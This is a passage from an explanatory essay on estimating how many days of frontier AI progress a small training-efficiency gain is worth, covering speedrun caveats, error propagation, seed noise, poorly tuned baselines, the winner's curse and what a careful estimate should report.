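A share of human progress also has to be measured on a log scale before we can convert it into days. An agent that halved the original 45-minute training time would have saved more than half as many minutes as entrants had by March 2026, but made only a fifth of the progress on a log scale. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) largely avoids this problem by scoring agents on one record at a time, since most single records save only a small part of the total.

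### Why contest days aren't frontier days

The contest's rules fix the training text and how it is split into tokens, so the records exclude gains from better data, one of the main sources of progress at the frontier. In January 2025, an entrant used a better tokenizer to reach 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99. That 1.08-fold speedup was worth about a week of progress at the early rate, but it doesn't appear in the official history.

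The contest also rewards changes that would be useless to a company training a large model. One of the agents in METR's study stopped updating part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time only if training ends at a preset loss, whereas a company wants the lowest loss it can reach within its budget.

Other gains depend on the particular chips. The hobbyist found that training ran faster when the model had 56 or 72 of one kind of parameter instead of 64, perhaps because of how the chips read memory. The change saved about 1.5 seconds, or about four days of progress at the pace of the time. A developer with a different model or different chips would have no reason to expect the same benefit.

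Finally, the speedrun measures training time rather than FLOP. The PyTorch upgrade made training 9% faster, but its CEG in FLOP is probably close to 1, and every PyTorch user could get the new version for free. The switch to FlexAttention also relied on a tool that its developers had only just released, and METR describes the contest entry as essentially a migration to it. Another entrant would probably have made the same switch within weeks, so most of the credit for those 32 days belongs to FlexAttention's developers.

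## How uncertain is the final number of days?

The invented technique, with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.05, advances the frontier by 6.6 days before any corrections. Correcting for scale, adoption and rediscovery lowers this figure. The three values below are illustrative assumptions.

- Half of the gain survives at frontier scale, measured on a logarithmic scale, which leaves 3.3 days.
- Frontier developers realise half of that, because some don't adopt the technique or already have something as good, which leaves 1.6 days.
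- On average, 37% of the advance remains after a year, because somebody else may have found the technique by then, which leaves 0.6 days.

### Combining the errors

Since we multiply the corrections, errors are easiest to express as factors. Suppose errors in the growth rate, the scale correction and the adoption correction could each double or halve the answer, and an error in persistence could change it by a factor of 2.5. If all four errors moved the answer in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2.5 = 20.

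Independent errors rarely line up like that. Some push the answer up while others push it down, and the squares of their logarithms add:

total log error = √(3 × (ln 2)² + (ln 2.5)²) ≈ 1.51, and e^1.51 ≈ 4.5.

The result is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 4.5 either way, which gives a range of roughly 0.1 to 3 days. This range has a 90% chance of containing the true value if each input range has the same chance of containing its own true value and the log errors follow bell curves.

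The uncertainty comes from several inputs. Even if we knew exactly how much of the advance would remain after a year, the other three inputs would still leave the number of days uncertain by a factor of 3.3.

### Linked errors and all-or-nothing outcomes

The rule fails when the errors are related. Companies test a technique before using it in an expensive training run, so they probably won't adopt one that fails at scale. If the scale and adoption errors always moved together, the total factor would be 6 instead of 4.5. Errors can also offset each other. Everybody may adopt an obvious technique, but somebody else might soon have found it anyway. If the adoption and persistence errors always moved in opposite directions, the factor would fall to 2.7.

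Links between factors can also change the central estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the gain holds fully at frontier scale, that it otherwise vanishes, and that developers adopt the technique only if it holds. Multiplying by one half for scale and again for adoption would count the same failure twice, giving 0.6 days instead of the correct 1.2.

The range of 0.1 to 3 days also leaves out zero, which may be the most likely outcome. If the adoption correction means a 50% chance that the leading developers use the technique at all, there is an 18% chance of a 3.3-day lead after a year and an 82% chance of no lead. The range describes our uncertainty about the average of these outcomes, which is still 0.6 days.

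A simulation can handle these complications by drawing each input at random many times and calculating the result each time. Tadepalli used 200,000 draws to study whether AI research could accelerate itself, which required two quantities to exceed 1. Both had the growth of research staff as their denominator, so each draw used the same growth value for both. Combining best guesses can be misleading. One quantity was 3.45 when calculated from the best guess for every input, but its median across the draws was 2.01, because the best guesses for two inputs were well above the middle of their ranges.

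### Which inputs matter

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Days after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of effective compute | 15 | 225 to 4 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Share of the log gain that survives at scale | 50% | 25% to 100% | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Share realised by frontier developers | 50% | 25% to 100% | 0.3 to 1.2 |
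| Share remaining after a year | 37% | 15% to 92% | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Measured gain | 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.10 | 0 to 1.2 |

The number of days depends on the logarithm of the growth rate in algorithmic efficiency, so it varies much less than the growth rate itself. Anson Ho's 80% interval for that growth rate, published by Epoch AI, runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50 a year. Across this 25-fold range, the technique's research-time equivalent changes only about 5.6-fold, from 26 days to 4.6. The frontier advance changes even less, from 7.7 days to 3.2 if training compute grows fivefold a year.

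The logarithm reduces the uncertainty less when growth is slow. Whitfill's criticism implies a low figure for efficiency growth of 13% a year, which would make the research-time equivalent 146 days.

Error in the measured gain matters more for techniques with small gains, because their number of days is nearly proportional to m − 1. An error of 0.05 on a gain of 2 changes the frontier advance by about 4%. The same error on a gain of 1.05 gives anything from zero to 13 days before the corrections. The factor of 4.5 can't include this error, because dividing a positive number of days by a factor never gives zero.

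### Can an experiment detect a gain of 1.05?

On the invented loss curve used to explain how researchers measure gains, 1% more compute lowers a loss of 3.00 by about 0.002, so a gain of 1.05 lowers it by a little under 0.01.

The measured gain is uncertain because training runs vary by chance. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) repeatedly trained a language model with 51 million active parameters, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the selection of training text. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0036, so the difference in loss between one run with the technique and one without it has a 95% margin of error of about 0.01. On our curve, a measured gain of 1.05 therefore has a range of 1.00 to 1.10. Four runs of each version would halve the gain's margin of error, but narrowing it to ±0.01 would take about 26 runs of each.

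The noise also depends on the set-up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found little variation at 111 million parameters, except at high learning rates. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise in their own experiments. Testing on more text won't necessarily reduce it much. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the seed caused most of the variation in a 50-million-parameter model, and the limited amount of test text caused much less.

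Large runs can be more consistent. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a study of training with 4-bit numbers, ran one recipe three times on each of two models, using a trillion tokens per run. The validation losses differed by at most 0.04% for one model and 0.064% for the other. But a given gain changes the loss less in a large model, because less removable loss is left. Far along our invented curve, at a loss of 1.90, a gain of 1.05 lowers the loss by only 0.08%.

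Benchmark scores are noisier still. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the training text came in the same order.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that allow a rough conversion from compute gains to benchmark scores. The baseline's average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points between seeds. Going from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters on the same amount of text, which takes about 2.5 times as much compute, raised the score by 1.6 points. At that rate, a technique equivalent to 1.05 times as much compute adds less than 0.1 points. A researcher would need nearly 50 runs of each version to tell that gain from zero with reasonable confidence.

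### Badly tuned baselines

Repeating an experiment doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline, because the same error appears every time. Settings other than the learning rate matter too. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises to its peak) and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. On our invented curve, a fall of that size equals a gain of about 1.2, so neglecting those two settings in the baseline could make a technique that has no effect seem to bring AI forward by 25 days.

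Careful tuning still leaves some error. Wen and colleagues treated any settings within 0.0064 of the lowest loss they had found as near-optimal. On our curve, that difference in loss corresponds to about 3% of compute, more than half of the gain we are trying to measure. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls late in training, so a comparison made before training ends can favour the wrong one.

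*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune in an AdamW baseline and recommends spending similar effort tuning each method. Zhao and colleagues instead kept every setting fixed, because tuning each method separately makes it hard to tell whether the method or the tuning caused an improvement. Their approach tests whether a technique works without adjustment. An estimate for a frontier advance should compare two well-tuned methods, because a leading company will tune whatever it uses.

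### Reporting only the successes

Researchers try many ideas and mostly publish the ones that seem to work. Suppose a team tests 20 worthless techniques, training one model with each technique and a new baseline model for each comparison. With Sengupta's level of noise and our loss curve, the best of the 20 will on average appear to have a gain of about 1.05. If the team publishes only that result, readers will see a technique that looks just like our invented one.

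This effect, known as the winner's curse, occurs whenever people select results by a noisy score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied it in programs that repeatedly change a language model's instructions and keep the changes that score best. Selecting with 256 test questions instead of 16 reduced the overstatement of the final score by 13.6 percentage points on one classification task and 12.5 on another, though only the second result was statistically clear. These numbers don't carry over to pretraining experiments, but those experiments involve the same kind of selection.

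Attempts to reproduce published improvements suggest that the problem is common. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 changes to the transformer in a shared set-up, and many brought no improvement. Zhao and colleagues did the same with 19 newer changes in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Six seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and the other seven were too close to the baseline to tell.

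With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 62% chance of at least one false alarm if none of the changes has any effect. When Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, only two improvements remained. One of these, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

One success out of 19 is probably too pessimistic, because a strict threshold rejects real but small gains, and some of the changes might have worked with settings tuned for them. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline again, including the one that passed both tests. But the baseline at that size was a single run, so if it scored unusually badly by chance, all seven looked better than they were.

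### Comparisons and upper bounds

A comparison between two techniques can be much more reliable than either number of days, because the ratio doesn't depend on how fast effective compute grows. If developers adopt techniques with gains of 1.2 and 1.05 on the same date, the ratio of their frontier advances is ln(1.2) ÷ ln(1.05), or about 3.7. The advances are 25 and 6.6 days if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and 12 and 3.2 days if it grows 250-fold.

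The other corrections cancel only if they are the same for both techniques, and measurement errors don't cancel. If the smaller gain could be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.10, the larger technique is worth at least 1.9 times as many days, and the ratio has no upper limit. Comparisons between techniques with similar gains are especially unreliable. Among the seven promising changes that Zhao and colleagues tested at both model sizes, the one that ranked first in the smaller model ranked sixth in the larger one.

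An upper bound can be firm even when the central estimate is uncertain. For the invented technique, assume a gain of 1.10, the top of the measured range, with full adoption and no rediscovery. Assume also that better algorithms contribute nothing else, so effective compute grows only fivefold a year. The frontier advance is then 22 days, which is far above our central estimate but low enough to reject a claim that the technique brought AI forward by six months.

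The upper bound holds only if the gain does not grow with scale, which needs separate evidence. It also covers only the direct saving in compute, so a technique that attracts new investment could exceed it. The lower bound for a small technique is almost always zero.

### Why small advances can't simply be summed

Suppose researchers publish 100 techniques in a year, each with a claimed gain of 1.05. Together, these would advance the frontier by 658 days. But if algorithmic efficiency triples each year and effective compute grows 15-fold, all algorithmic progress in a year advances the frontier by only 148 days. Most of the claimed gains must be wrong, duplicated or unused at the frontier.

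Wen and colleagues list eight optimizers that researchers had claimed were twice as fast as AdamW. Most are alternatives to one another, so their gains, at 93 days each, can't all be added up to get about two years. The largest speed-up in Wen and colleagues' own tests was worth only 45 days.

Techniques that aren't direct alternatives can still overlap. In Sengupta's experiment, adding a gate to the model's attention mechanism lowered the loss by 0.019 when it was the only change. On our curve, that is a gain of about 1.10, or 13 days. But the gate brought no measurable benefit when averaged over combinations with four other changes. Sengupta had made another part of the model smaller to make room for the gate, so a gate added without that reduction might do better. The larger gains mostly added up, with small but repeatable interactions.

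Measuring the overlap between two changes takes more work than measuring the gain from one. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on how to pay contributors to open research contests, points out that measuring overlap requires four versions of the model: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. All four results are noisy, so a reliable answer needs many runs.

Summing the gains from many techniques averages out independent errors but not shared ones. If 20 techniques each have a true gain of 1.05 and an independent error of 0.05, the error in their combined log gain is about 23%. But if all 20 papers used the same badly tuned baseline, every gain is too large, and the total is too large by a similar proportion. An error in the growth rate also affects every technique equally.

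### What a careful estimate should report

An estimate should state whether it is a research-time equivalent or a frontier advance, and the date at which it applies. It should also give:

- the measured gain with its margin of error, the metric, the amount of compute and the number of runs;
- how the researchers tuned the baseline, and how many other techniques they tried;
- the growth rate used and the period it comes from;
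- each correction separately, with its range and any links between them;
- the chance that the effect is zero, and an upper bound with its assumptions.

For the invented technique, an estimate might read: "One pair of small training runs gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.05, with a 95% range of 1.00 to 1.10. If the gain is real, the frontier will be an average of about 0.6 days ahead after a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 3 days. The most likely lead is zero, and the direct effect is at most 22 days unless the gain grows with scale."
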